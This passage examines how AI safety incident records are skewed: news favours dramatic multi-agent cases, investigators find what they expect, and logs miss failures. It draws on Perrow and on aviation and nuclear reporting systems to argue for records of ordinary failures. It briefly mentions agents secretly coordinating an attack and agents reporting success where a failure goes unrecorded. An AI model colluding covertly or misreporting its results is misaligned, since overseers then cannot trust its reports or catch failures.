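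Anderson observes that three of the most prominent recent AI safety incidents involved several agents, but prominence depends partly on what makes the news. A group of agents that secretly coordinates an attack will be reported, while a single agent that deletes a file by mistake seldom is. Investigators' expectations also affect which causes they find. MIT Technology Review remarked in 2000 that people who examine disasters had come to look for unexpected interactions and often found them. Perrow adds that after an accident, investigators blame the conditions they find at the plant, but nobody checks how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

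Records can also understate interaction failures. If every agent reports success, a failure may go unrecorded, and a company that restarts a jammed system may log only the part it restarted. Experiments have a selection bias, since researchers such as Shen and colleagues choose tasks likely to cause trouble.

The nuclear industry's event reports are more useful for comparing frequencies because they include minor events. In aviation, a confidential US system run independently of the regulator was receiving more than 4,000 reports of incidents and near accidents a year by the time of Perrow's 1999 edition. It received so many partly because it gave people who reported a problem immunity in most cases. To compare how often single agents and groups fail, AI developers would need similar records of ordinary failures, along with the number of tasks each had attempted.
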